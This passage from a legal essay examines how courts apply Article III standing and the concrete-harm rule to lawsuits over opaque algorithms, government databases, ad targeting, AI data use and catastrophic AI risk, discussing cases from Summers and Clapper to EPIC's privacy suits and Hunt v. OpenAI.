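The Court applied the same limit to public comments in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (Scalia, 2009). The Forest Service had exempted small fire-rehabilitation and timber-salvage projects from its usual process of notice, comment and appeal. Several environmental groups sued, objecting at first to a particular project in California, where one of their members used the forest. They settled that part of the case but still wanted the courts to strike down the exemption everywhere.

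The groups then relied on a member who intended to visit other national forests. The Court held, five to four, that his intention was too vague, because accepting it would let him challenge any government action in any part of those forests. The groups also argued that the exemption had denied them the chance to comment. Scalia answered that a "procedural right *in vacuo*", meaning one not tied to a concrete interest, does not create standing.

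Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have asked whether there was a "realistic threat" that the exemption would harm some of the groups' members, even if nobody could say where or when. A law review article named after the case, *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, suggests that the ruling arguably made procedural claims harder to bring than they were under footnote 7. On a narrower reading, the neighbour of the dam would still have had standing because she could name both a project and a threat to her home, whereas the groups had settled their dispute over the only project they had tied to a particular member.

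Even on the narrow reading, the rule is hard to meet when the skipped procedure is a public notice. The groups had to identify a logging project that threatened a member, but they had lost the notices that would have told them about upcoming projects. People are much less likely to notice an agency running their names through new software than loggers arriving in a forest.

### EPIC's suits over missing privacy assessments

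The privacy impact assessment is the closest thing to an environmental impact statement for federal computer systems. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete one before it starts certain collections of personal information. The assessment must explain what information the agency will collect and why, how it will use and protect it, and who it will share it with. The agency must publish the assessment "if practicable". People enforce the assessment requirement through the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging federal agencies in court.

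EPIC has tried to enforce this duty three times and failed each time. The first attempt concerned a commission on election integrity that President Trump set up in 2017. Its vice chair, Kris Kobach, asked every state for voter records, including party membership, voting history and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, where state law made them public. The commission had not prepared an assessment, so EPIC asked a court to order it to produce one and to stop collecting data until it had.

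In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity*, the D.C. Circuit held that EPIC probably lacked standing. The court read section 208 as protecting individuals, in this case voters, and observed that "EPIC is not a voter". As far as it could tell, EPIC had no members who were voters. EPIC wanted the assessment so that it could inform the public, but the court held that this was not the interest Congress had in mind. The court also noted that EPIC's two requests conflicted, because if the commission stopped collecting data, it would no longer need to write an assessment.

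The lawsuit may still have had an effect, since EPIC (2017) reports that its initial filing led the commission to suspend the collection and delete the voter data. The court recorded that only Arkansas had sent data and that the commission deleted it unopened.

EPIC changed its bylaws in January 2018 to create dues-paying members, on whose behalf it could sue. That March, the Commerce Department announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. The department agreed that it had to assess the privacy risks, but believed it could wait until it was ready to send the questionnaires. EPIC said the assessments were due before the announcement. Its lawyers, Rotenberg, Butler and colleagues, later reprinted the D.C. Circuit's 2019 ruling in their *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

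Judge David Sentelle accepted that EPIC now had members but found that none of them had suffered an injury. He called collecting data without an assessment a "bare procedural violation", a phrase from *Spokeo*. The members would suffer a privacy harm if the Census Bureau disclosed their answers, but federal law forbids that, and Sentelle saw no reason to think a late assessment would make the bureau more likely to break the law. He also wrote that the main purpose of an assessment is to improve how an agency stores and shares data, not to discourage collection. That reading makes footnote 7 less useful to people who object to the collection itself, because the procedure would not be designed to protect them from it.

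Sentelle also held that section 208 gives the public no general right to information. EPIC called this counterintuitive because agencies are supposed to publish their assessments. The criticism has some merit, since an assessment meant only to improve an agency's internal decisions wouldn't need to be published. But Congress required publication only where practicable, which only weakly supports a right to read every assessment.

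The administration withdrew the citizenship question anyway in July 2019, after the Supreme Court ruled in a related case. Some of the plaintiffs were states that expected to lose federal money if the question discouraged people from answering the census. This gave them a financial stake, so the Court could examine the government's reasons for adding the question.

### Surveillance by the Postal Service

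EPIC's third suit involved AI. Since at least 2018, the Postal Service's law enforcement arm had run the Internet Covert Operations Program, or iCOP. EPIC says iCOP officers adopted false identities online and looked for "inflammatory" posts and upcoming protests. They also used Clearview AI, a facial recognition product that compares a photograph with more than 3 billion images from social media and other sites and returns links to the person's profiles. Yahoo News revealed in April 2021 that iCOP had used such tools to monitor protesters the previous summer. EPIC asked for the programme's privacy assessment, and the Postal Service searched its files and found none.

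In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Postal Service* (2022), two EPIC members said in sworn statements that they used social media regularly and that Clearview's database probably contained their names or pictures. Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who had ruled for EPIC against the AI commission, dismissed the case for lack of standing, so he did not decide whether the Postal Service had to write an assessment.

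McFadden rejected the informational injury because the D.C. Circuit had already done so twice, and he reminded EPIC's lawyers of their duty not to keep raising arguments that binding precedent rules out. On privacy, he noted that EPIC had objected only to the use of facial recognition without an assessment, and had not alleged that the Postal Service had disclosed, or was likely to disclose, anything about EPIC's members. He accepted that bringing Clearview's information into postal records was arguably a disclosure. But the D.C. Circuit had held in the truck drivers' case that even a false record causes no concrete injury if it stays inside a government database, so he thought an accurate one could not either.

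It is hard to think of anyone who could have brought this case successfully. EPIC had no privacy of its own to lose, and its members could say only that they were probably in a database that iCOP officers might search. Someone the officers had identified would have been a better plaintiff, and the complaint alleged that they had identified several people. But under McFadden's reasoning, even that person would have needed to show that the Postal Service had passed on her information or was likely to.

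That might have been possible, because EPIC says iCOP's reports went to other parts of the federal government. But the person would have had to learn that a covert programme had named her in one of them. Some courts would also have doubted that she had lost any privacy if the information came from her public social media pages.

Six days after the dismissal, EPIC (2022) announced that the Postal Service's inspector general had found that iCOP exceeded its law enforcement authority. Officers had searched for words such as "protest" and "attack" while deliberately leaving out terms that would have connected the results to the mail. The inspector general had reached a conclusion that the court never considered, but it concerned the searches and did not give EPIC the assessment it had asked for.

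### Voters flagged as non-citizens

In 2025 EPIC joined another challenge to a government database, and this time the plaintiffs could point to people the system directly affected. The Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE, a service that government agencies use to check people's immigration status. In May 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter lists. The Privacy Act requires an agency to give 30 days' notice of a new use of its records and to invite comments. The department published its notice that October, more than five months after the launch. Its internal documents described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Act.

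They also warned of false results. People who got a Social Security number before they became citizens don't have to report the change right away, so their files may still list them as foreigners. Texas used SAVE to check its voters and asked at least four members of the League of Women Voters to prove their citizenship. It cancelled the registrations of at least two.

The League and EPIC won in June 2026. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Sooknanan (2026) held that the burden on these voters gave the League standing for all its claims, including the complaint about the missing notice. The voters did not need to prove that public comments would have changed the department's plans.

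Sooknanan also found a privacy injury in the disclosure of Social Security records to the department and the states. She cited a 2026 ruling by the full Fourth Circuit, which compared such disclosures to intrusion upon seclusion, even when the person does not know about them. Her finding is more generous than McFadden's view of the postal programme. But the people in her case had given their details to one agency for one purpose, while Clearview had gathered pictures from the internet.

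The U.S. Supreme Court took up the case, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), in September. The majority agreed that the groups probably had standing, relying on a single Louisiana voter whose Social Security record did not show that she had become a citizen. Without Sooknanan's order, she would probably have had to send in more proof, and the majority treated having to do so as an injury. But it suspended the order because it thought a 1996 immigration law probably allowed the agencies to share the data despite the Privacy Act.

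The groups therefore got a ruling on standing but still lost, at least for now. EPIC's census case also concerned citizenship information, but no official was going to use an individual's answer to make a decision about that person, whereas SAVE's results could keep someone from voting.

### Formulas that cost people jobs or care

People have had more success challenging government algorithms that have already caused them a loss. They usually rely on due process, the constitutional protection that Merck tried to use as an analogue. It covers public jobs as well as benefits that the law entitles someone to receive. Due process is a procedural right, but a plaintiff who has lost such a job or benefit does not need footnote 7 to show a concrete harm.

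Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test scores. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district could fire teachers based on these ratings. Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014. Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers* explains that teachers received summary reports and lists of the students linked to them, but not the algorithms or the full data for comparison. A private company owned the software and kept it secret.

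The district asked Judge Smith to rule in its favour without a trial. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), he rejected most of the teachers' constitutional arguments but let their claim about unfair procedure continue. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reports his finding that the teachers had "no meaningful way" to check that their scores were correct. He also thought a court could protect the teachers without exposing the company's trade secrets, by stopping the district from using secret scores to make such decisions.

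The case settled that October, so no court finally decided whether the district had broken the law. The district agreed to limit its use of the scores and to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss teacher evaluations. The national teachers' union, AFT, says the district also paid $237,000 towards the costs of the lawsuit.

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to decide how much money adults with developmental disabilities could spend on care. Some of them sued after their budgets fell and the state did not properly explain why. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula violated due process because it was unreliable enough to produce arbitrary results. He could examine the quality of the formula's data because the plaintiffs depended on the money it allocated.

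In 2016 Arkansas also began using a formula, instead of nurses' judgment, to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Some people lost many hours a week, and several of them sued in state court. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule that had introduced the formula because the state had not given the public proper notice. This was a purely procedural breach, much like the one in *Summers*. The Article III test did not apply in state court, but these plaintiffs would have met it easily because they had lost help with getting out of bed and eating. They would not have had to prove that proper notice would have saved that help.

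These victories do not extend to everyone whom an algorithm judges. Due process does not bind private employers like Walmart, and even a claim against the government requires a protected interest, such as property or liberty. A teacher who already has a protected job has a stronger claim than a first-time applicant whom the same school district's software rejects, because an applicant usually has no property interest in the job.

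### Assessments and audits of AI

A duty to assess an AI system may resemble the duty to study a dam. People who live near a dam know that they do, but someone who wants to challenge a skipped AI assessment in court first has to find out that the system played a part in a decision about her. She also needs a law that lets her sue over the omission.

New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates the second problem. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test them for bias within the year before use, and must publish a summary of the results. A candidate rejected by an unaudited tool has a concrete interest in that audit, while a New Yorker who never applied probably doesn't. But the city enforces the law through fines, and the law does not expressly allow candidates to sue over a missing audit. They can still bring a discrimination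 claim under other laws, but they need evidence of discrimination, not just of a missed audit.

If the city let candidates sue, it is unclear how far footnote 7 would help them in federal court. Scalia was writing about a government agency that approves a project. A candidate could argue that the same logic applies to a private employer, since she can't know what an audit would have found either. The employer would probably be right to reply that she still has to connect the tool to her rejection.

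In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and complete an AI impact assessment before using it. The agency must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances.

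The memorandum gives members of the public no right to sue if an agency ignores it. It is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to the others, and courts are generally reluctant to let outsiders enforce such instructions. Section 208 is a stronger basis for a claim because Congress enacted it, but it covers privacy and not other issues, such as whether a system makes accurate decisions.

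| What the agency or employer skipped | Who has a concrete interest | Whether that person can sue over the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy assessment under section 208 | Someone whose data the agency has disclosed, or probably will, in a way that harms her | Yes, through the APA |
| Impact assessment under M-25-21 | Someone who lost a benefit or another right because of the system | Probably not, but she may be able to challenge the decision itself |
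| Bias audit under Local Law 144 | A candidate whom the tool screened out | The law gives her no express right to, but she may have a discrimination claim |

Suppose an agency uses a high-impact system to review disability payments and never carries out the assessment. A man whose payments stop has standing to challenge that decision. He can argue, as the Idaho plaintiffs did, that the system is too unreliable to satisfy due process, and he can use the missing assessment as evidence that the agency never checked. If his payments continue, he probably has no case, even if the untested system reviews his file every month. To sue before he loses anything, he would have to show that the system is likely to make a mistake about him, and the missing assessment might have provided that evidence.

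## Hidden exclusion, future risk and suits by advocacy groups

A court may find no injury in several quite different situations. Suppose a landlord uses software to decide who sees an advert for a cheap flat. A woman who has just bought a house never sees the advert and loses nothing. Another woman would have rented the flat but never sees the advert, so she has lost the chance without knowing it. Everyone else in the city runs some risk that the landlord will leave them out next time.

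Dismissing the homeowner's claim does little harm, because there is nothing to compensate. The would-be tenant has the kind of injury that the concrete-harm rule is supposed to allow suits over, and only secrecy prevents her from proving it. The other residents' claims depend on how likely the harm is and how soon it might come. Judges dismiss all these claims in much the same words, so a ruling that a plaintiff has shown no injury is weak evidence that nobody was hurt.

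### Adverts that older renters never saw

In 2018 and early 2019 Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., was looking for a home to rent. Several property companies were advertising apartments in the area on Facebook, but only to users aged 50 or younger. The adverts never appeared in her News Feed, and in 2019 she bought a home instead. When she learned of the age limit, she sued the companies under local anti-discrimination and consumer laws.

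In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), Judge Rushing held for the Fourth Circuit that Opiotennione had no standing. Rushing accepted that discrimination can be an injury in itself, but only to someone who has personally been denied equal treatment. Otherwise everyone over 50 could sue. Opiotennione had not asked the companies for anything or looked for their apartments through a search engine. Her search for their apartments consisted of scrolling through Facebook and waiting. Anyone could read the rental details on the companies' own websites.

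Rushing also doubted that the age limit had made any difference to the plaintiff. Advertisers pay Facebook for a limited number of displays or clicks, and Facebook's algorithm selects which users in the target audience receive an advert. Many younger users never saw these adverts either.

That is a good answer to one plaintiff but a weaker one to older renters as a group. Suppose a company pays to show an advert to 10,000 people in a city where 200,000 Facebook users are 50 or younger and 100,000 are older. With the age limit, no older user sees it. Without the limit, about 3,333 of them would if Facebook chose at random. Each older user can therefore show only a one-in-thirty chance that the limit kept her from seeing the advert. A court that asks each plaintiff whether she would probably have seen it will turn them all away.

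Opiotennione tried to avoid this problem by arguing that she had lost an equal chance of receiving the adverts. Several civil rights groups supported her in the *Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2021), comparing her to a Black customer served at a restaurant's kitchen window while white customers have waiters. Both can eat there, but the groups argued that the extra effort and humiliation are injuries. Rushing's opinion suggests the reply that Opiotennione had not described any extra effort. A renter who had spent weeks searching other websites because Facebook showed her no housing adverts would have a stronger case.

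Facebook offered an explanation of its targeting to users who clicked a symbol in the corner of an advert and asked why they were seeing it. People who had not received the advert could not get this explanation.

### A friend at the next screen

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, was looking for housing in New York at about the same time. Her searches on Facebook Marketplace found nothing in Manhattan, where she wanted to live. In early 2019 she and a white friend sat side by side and ran the same search. The friend got more adverts for homes in places that Vargas preferred. Vargas sued Facebook because its advertising tools let landlords exclude groups such as women or people with children.

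The trial judge in *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* dismissed the case, partly because Vargas had not identified any advert that she had missed. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2023 by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to make her name the adverts when her complaint was that Facebook had concealed them from her. Only paid adverts used the targeting tools, and Vargas had not said whether the adverts her friend saw were paid. The majority thought it plausible that at least one was, given how much paid advertising Facebook carries. If none was, she would lose on the merits.

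Judge Owens dissented. He pointed out that paid adverts carry the label "Sponsored", so users can recognise them. He also thought Vargas had not ruled out the possibility that nobody was advertising a suitable home on Facebook. Goldman, in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, likewise notes that Vargas's different results may have had nothing to do with how landlords set up their adverts.

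The facts explain most of the difference between the two cases. Vargas searched and could compare her results with someone else's, while Opiotennione waited and had no comparison. Rushing distinguished *Vargas* on this ground in a footnote. But the judges also differed in how much they would infer before discovery. The Ninth Circuit filled a gap in Vargas's complaint in her favour, whereas the Fourth Circuit would not assume that Opiotennione would have received the adverts without the age limit. Owens's dissent reasons much as Rushing did, so Vargas might have found it harder to win in the Fourth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit also did not publish its decision as precedent, which limits its value to others.

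Opiotennione had been a plaintiff in Vargas's lawsuit but did not join the appeal. She also sued Facebook over adverts for financial services, and a California judge dismissed that case in 2020 for much the same reason the Fourth Circuit later gave.

Vargas's method is easy to use and works well for a public search page, where two friends can type in the same words. It is much less useful to a job applicant, because two friends can't honestly submit the same career history to an employer, and neither would see the score.

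### What Google could have done

Matt Dinerstein stayed twice at the University of Chicago's hospital in June 2015. The university later gave Google several years of patient records, including his, to train software that would predict patients' medical needs. The university had agreed to remove names and other direct identifiers but keep the treatment dates. Dinerstein had carried a smartphone with Google apps during his stays, and he argued that Google could identify his records by matching the phone's location history to those dates.

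In *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), Dinerstein did not allege that Google had identified him, and Google's contract with the University of Chicago forbade it from doing so. Chief Judge Sykes of the Seventh Circuit found that the closest historical analogue to his claim was publicity given to private life. Dinerstein could not cite a case in which anyone had won such a claim over anonymous information, and Sykes doubted that disclosing such information could cause any injury. The court treated the possibility that Google might identify him later as hypothetical, according to *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (Morgan Lewis, 2023).

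On the facts he alleged, Dinerstein is probably like the homeowner who lost nothing. If a Google employee had secretly broken the contract and identified him, he would be like the would-be tenant, but his complaint would have been the same because he had no way to find out. The ruling therefore relies on Google having kept a promise that patients could not verify, although the university could presumably have enforced it.

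A lawsuit over Google's AI model Gemini ran into the same difficulty. Two users complained that Google had switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, after previously letting people choose. They said Gemini could have gathered financial, medical and other sensitive details from their messages. On July 7, 2026, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because the users had not said which of their data, if any, Gemini had used. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), she noted that they had seen no sign of this, such as targeted adverts or personalised suggestions. She gave them 21 days to amend the complaint.

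She also refused an injunction, because the users could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. That is a sensible reason to deny an injunction to people who know about the setting, but the setting doesn't help people who have never noticed it.

Wen (2026), writing for a law firm that defends companies in class actions, draws the broad lesson from the case that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not what it could do. The rule is fair when the tool's effects are visible, but when they are hidden it protects a company that reads people's messages and never acts on them in a way they might notice. Plaintiffs do better when they can describe the collection itself. *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier, another federal judge in California had let users of Google's Chrome browser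 pursue wiretapping and privacy claims. The parties there disputed whether the users had consented to the collection.

### Secret surveillance and the chain of possibilities

A plaintiff who cannot show that she has already been harmed can argue that she soon will be. The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, a Supreme Court decision from February 2013. In 2008 Congress had made it easier for the government to monitor the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. A special court that sits in secret approves the government's general procedures. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued on the day the law took effect. They regularly communicated with people the government was likely to be monitoring, and they expected it to collect their side of the conversations.

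The Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that their fear depended on five separate events:

1. The government would decide to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would use the 2008 law to do so, and not one of its other powers.
3. The special court would approve its procedures.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages.
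5. The plaintiffs would be parties to the particular messages it intercepted.

Alito put no probabilities on these five steps, but if each were 90 percent likely and independent of the others, all five would happen 59 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, all five would happen 33 percent of the time. The second step also created a causation problem, because even a plaintiff who could prove an interception would have to show which law the government had used. A job applicant scored by several hiring programs would face a similar problem if she did not know which of them had given her a low score.

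In dissent, Justice Breyer thought the harm was about as likely as most future events that people predict from common sense. The government had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving a client of Scott McKay, one of the lawyers who sued. Breyer's view is more realistic because the steps in Alito's chain are not independent. A government that wants to monitor someone will usually take all of them.

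The plaintiffs could not prove they were being monitored because the list of targets was secret. At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was monitoring them. Alito called this "puzzling". The burden of proof was on the plaintiffs, he wrote, and a terrorist could use such a procedure to find out whether he was under surveillance. Even if only the judge saw the answer, the decision to dismiss the case or let it continue would reveal it.

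The second reason is specific to surveillance, since a landlord who confirms that its software excluded a particular renter does not endanger anyone. But Alito's point about the burden of proof applies to every plaintiff, so *Clapper* helps companies as well as intelligence agencies.

The plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid interception, for example by flying abroad to talk in person. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (Willamette Law Online, 2013) summarises the Court's ruling that choosing to spend money to reduce a possible harm does not create standing. The Eleventh Circuit later reached the same conclusion about the money Jessica Nelson spent on postage.

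Alito conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, which might reasonably lead people to spend money to avoid it. The following year, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the Court stated the test as either a certainly impending injury or a substantial risk. The Court has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial. Under *TransUnion*, meeting either standard can support an injunction but not damages.

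Courts have applied the lower standard to a dispute over AI training. Two news publishers sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stripped identifying details, such as authors' names, from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2024), the judge found no substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce the plaintiffs' articles, partly because it had learned from so much other material. The case has the same structure as that of the 3,333 missing adverts, because ChatGPT might be quite likely to copy somebody's article but very unlikely to copy any particular publisher's.

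### Lawsuits over catastrophic risk

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in May 2025 to keep its products out of the state until the company could show adequate safety measures. He explained his reasons in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, relying heavily on statements by industry leaders, including a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

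In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the federal court in Hawaii dismissed the complaint under *Clapper*. The complaint described harms that might happen, and the judge italicised the verbs in its claims that jobs "could" face disruption and AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Hunt's expertise did not help him, because knowing about a danger does not give a person a stake in it. He also had not explained how an order against OpenAI would protect Hawaii if other companies could go on offering similar systems there.

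The judge quoted a colleague in California who had dismissed an earlier complaint about AI's risks to humanity and reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". But she allowed Hunt to file a new complaint. He did so and asked for an immediate injunction, and on October 9, 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025).

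The judge faulted Hunt for not showing that AI would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. That reasoning is open to question, because the Supreme Court has said that a harm can be personal even if many people share it. Its example in *Spokeo* was a mass tort, such as a chemical leak, in which each victim suffers a separate injury. Similarly, a catastrophe that killed everyone in Hawaii would concretely harm each resident. The better ground for dismissing Hunt's case is that he had not shown that such a catastrophe was likely or imminent.

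It is unclear how likely a future harm must be for a group to sue over it. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about one in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could be expected to get the disease. The Supreme Court later rejected a similar statistical argument in *Summers*, the logging case, so the older ruling is now less secure.

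Even if the pesticide argument survives, it does not carry over easily to an AI catastrophe. Cancer cases occur more or less independently, so a small risk spread over many people makes it nearly certain that someone will be hurt. An AI catastrophe would strike everyone or no one. If it had a 1 percent chance of killing all half a million members, the expected number of deaths would be 5,000, far more than from the pesticide, but there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody died. Courts have no settled way to compare the two risks. An engineer might well consider the catastrophe more serious, but a judge applying *Clapper* could find the pesticide harm more imminent.

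Lawyers seem doubtful that anyone can win such a case before the harm occurs. AI executives increasingly describe their own technology as a possible threat to human existence, and in September 2026 Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* examined whether anyone could sue to prevent a disaster. The headline gave "Not So Fast" as the lawyers' answer.

The executives' warnings are of limited use as evidence because they are predictions about AI in general, and a plaintiff has to connect them to a particular system and a particular way of being harmed. Companies can also take a different position in court. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* reports that OpenAI tried to stop Russell, a professor who has long warned about AI, from testifying in its litigation with Elon Musk, and called his views "speculative" and "alarmist". Alito also called the plaintiffs' fears in *Clapper*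 "speculative", though the OpenAI dispute was about expert evidence.

A plaintiff would have a better chance with a narrower claim. For example, someone who lives beside a water plant might point to a specific AI system that controls the plant's chlorine and has a known fault and several near misses. She would be in much the same position as the neighbour of the dam. Suing more than one developer would also help with redressability. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (Public Citizen, 2026) announced a suit against five developers in November 2026.

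### When an organisation can sue for itself

Individuals rarely have the time or knowledge to challenge an opaque system, so advocacy groups often try to do it for them. Until recently, many appeals courts let a group sue if the defendant's conduct had forced it to divert money and staff from its other work.

The Supreme Court rejected the broad form of this argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration had relaxed its rules on mifepristone, an abortion pill. Doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion sued, although none of them prescribed the drug and the new rules required nothing of them. The associations said they had spent considerable time and money on studies of the drug's risks, petitions and public education. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering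 information and campaigning against a defendant's action.

The associations' main precedent was *Havens Realty*, in which the Court let a fair-housing group sue alongside Sylvia Coleman, the tester. Kavanaugh read the case narrowly but did not overrule it. The group ran a housing counselling service, and the landlord's lies to its employees about vacant apartments had directly interfered with that service. He compared the group to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying it with defective goods.

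On this reading, a research group that spends a million dollars to show that a hiring model is biased has no standing of its own, however good the research. A charity that helps people find housing might have standing if a landlord's chatbot gave its staff false answers about vacancies, because it needs that information to do its job. The research group, by contrast, chose to look for the problem. This distinction makes sense as a way to exclude groups that merely oppose a practice, but it is awkward for opaque systems, because their problems are often discovered only when someone goes looking.

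The associations also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. Kavanaugh answered, as the Court had in 1974, that this is no reason to find standing. He added that people who object to a policy can take their objections to Congress, regulators or voters.

An organisation may still sue on behalf of a member who has been harmed, as the League of Women Voters did for voters whom a government database had flagged as foreigners. The group must first find such a member. Justice Thomas wrote separately to question whether groups should be able to sue over a member's injury at all, but no other justice joined him.

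### Testers

Testers can uncover discrimination that its victims never notice. A tester controls the information the system receives, so she can change one characteristic and keep the others the same. Rejected applicants cannot do this because each has only one age, name and career.

Much of what is known about Facebook's adverts came from journalists and researchers who investigated them, as the sources cited in the civil rights groups' brief for Opiotennione show. The news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. The Markup, another news site, later found credit card adverts aimed at particular ages despite Facebook's rules. Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job adverts and gave Facebook the same broad audience for each. Facebook showed supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85 percent women, and taxi jobs to one that was 75 percent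 Black. Its software produced these differences by predicting who was likely to be interested, without any advertiser requesting them.

Whether testers can sue over what they find is less clear than it was after *Havens Realty*. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Laufer, the tester in the *Naranda* case, had brought similar suits against more than 600 hotels, including an inn in Maine that she did not plan to visit. After a court disciplined one of her lawyers over conduct in similar cases, she dropped all her pending suits and told the justices that there was nothing left to decide.

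The hotel suspected that Laufer was trying to avoid a bad precedent. Justice Barrett, writing for the Court, was not convinced and dismissed the case as moot, but warned that the Court might act differently if another plaintiff did the same. Only Justice Thomas reached the question of standing. He would have ruled against Laufer, reasoning that the law she sued under forbids discrimination against disabled people but does not give anyone a right to information as such.

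*Havens Realty* remains good law, but it protects testers under a statute that gives every person a right to truthful answers about housing. Few AI laws contain a similar right. Software tests also tend to use invented applicants, because a researcher may need thousands. These applicants have no legal rights, and the researcher has not been turned down for anything.

The results can still help a real plaintiff. A study showing that a system rejects older applicants twice as often would make chance a less likely explanation for an older applicant's own rejection. Judge Thomas of the Ninth Circuit accepted circumstantial evidence of this general kind in *Healy*, the case about mixed-up medical records. But a company can make such studies difficult. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political adverts, citing users' privacy.

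### Fair-housing groups against algorithms

Fair-housing groups have more experience of testing than most, and they have brought some of the main lawsuits over algorithms. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three local groups sued Facebook in New York. They had invented a property company and submitted dozens of adverts that excluded people such as women or families with children, and Facebook had accepted the adverts. The parties settled in March 2019, before any court ruled on whether the groups had standing. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode.

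It changed what advertisers could ask for, but the skew that Ali and colleagues found came from Facebook's own choices about how to deliver adverts. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, challenged such choices in February 2025, when it accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of showing adverts for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users. The group sued in the city's Superior Court, which Article III does not govern.

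A case against the data company CoreLogic arose after a Connecticut landlord refused in 2016 to let Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail move into her apartment. An accident had left Mikhail unable to walk or speak. The landlord refused because CoreLogic's software, CrimSAFE, had reported a disqualifying criminal record, but the software did not show the landlord's staff what the record was. The record was a shoplifting charge from before the accident, which prosecutors later dropped. Mikhail stayed in a nursing home for another year.

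Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018. After a trial, the judge ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not cover the company, because the landlord had chosen the software's settings and made the decision. But she found that CoreLogic had broken the FCRA by making it too hard for Arroyo to get her son's file. The case then went to the Second Circuit.

Arroyo's injury was plain, so standing was never her main problem, but the Center's claim to standing was weaker. Under *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, which the Supreme Court decided eleven months after the trial court's ruling, the money a housing group spends campaigning against screening software no longer counts as an injury. To have standing of its own, the Center would have to show that CrimSAFE had interfered with its services, such as counselling tenants.

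Tenants did better against the same business after it changed its name to SafeRent Solutions. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a housing voucher, was denied an apartment in 2021 because of a low SafeRent score. The management company told her about the score. She and others sued, and in November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent also agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an independent body had validated the score. Advocacy groups usually want this kind of outside testing, but the lawsuit that led to it needed a plaintiff who had been denied an apartment and knew the reason.

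### Whether the truth comes out in time

A defender of the concrete-harm rule could reply that secrets rarely last. Employees leak information, journalists investigate, and discovery in one case exposes evidence for another, which is how Thomas Merck learned about Walmart's hidden code. If serious harm usually comes to light, courts lose little by waiting until it does before they hear a suit.

The best evidence for this view comes from surveillance. Just over three months after *Clapper*, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a secret order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued within days. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that it had standing and that the call-records programme was illegal. *Clapper* concerned a different programme, but the leak gave the ACLU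 proof of what a court would otherwise have called a speculative fear.

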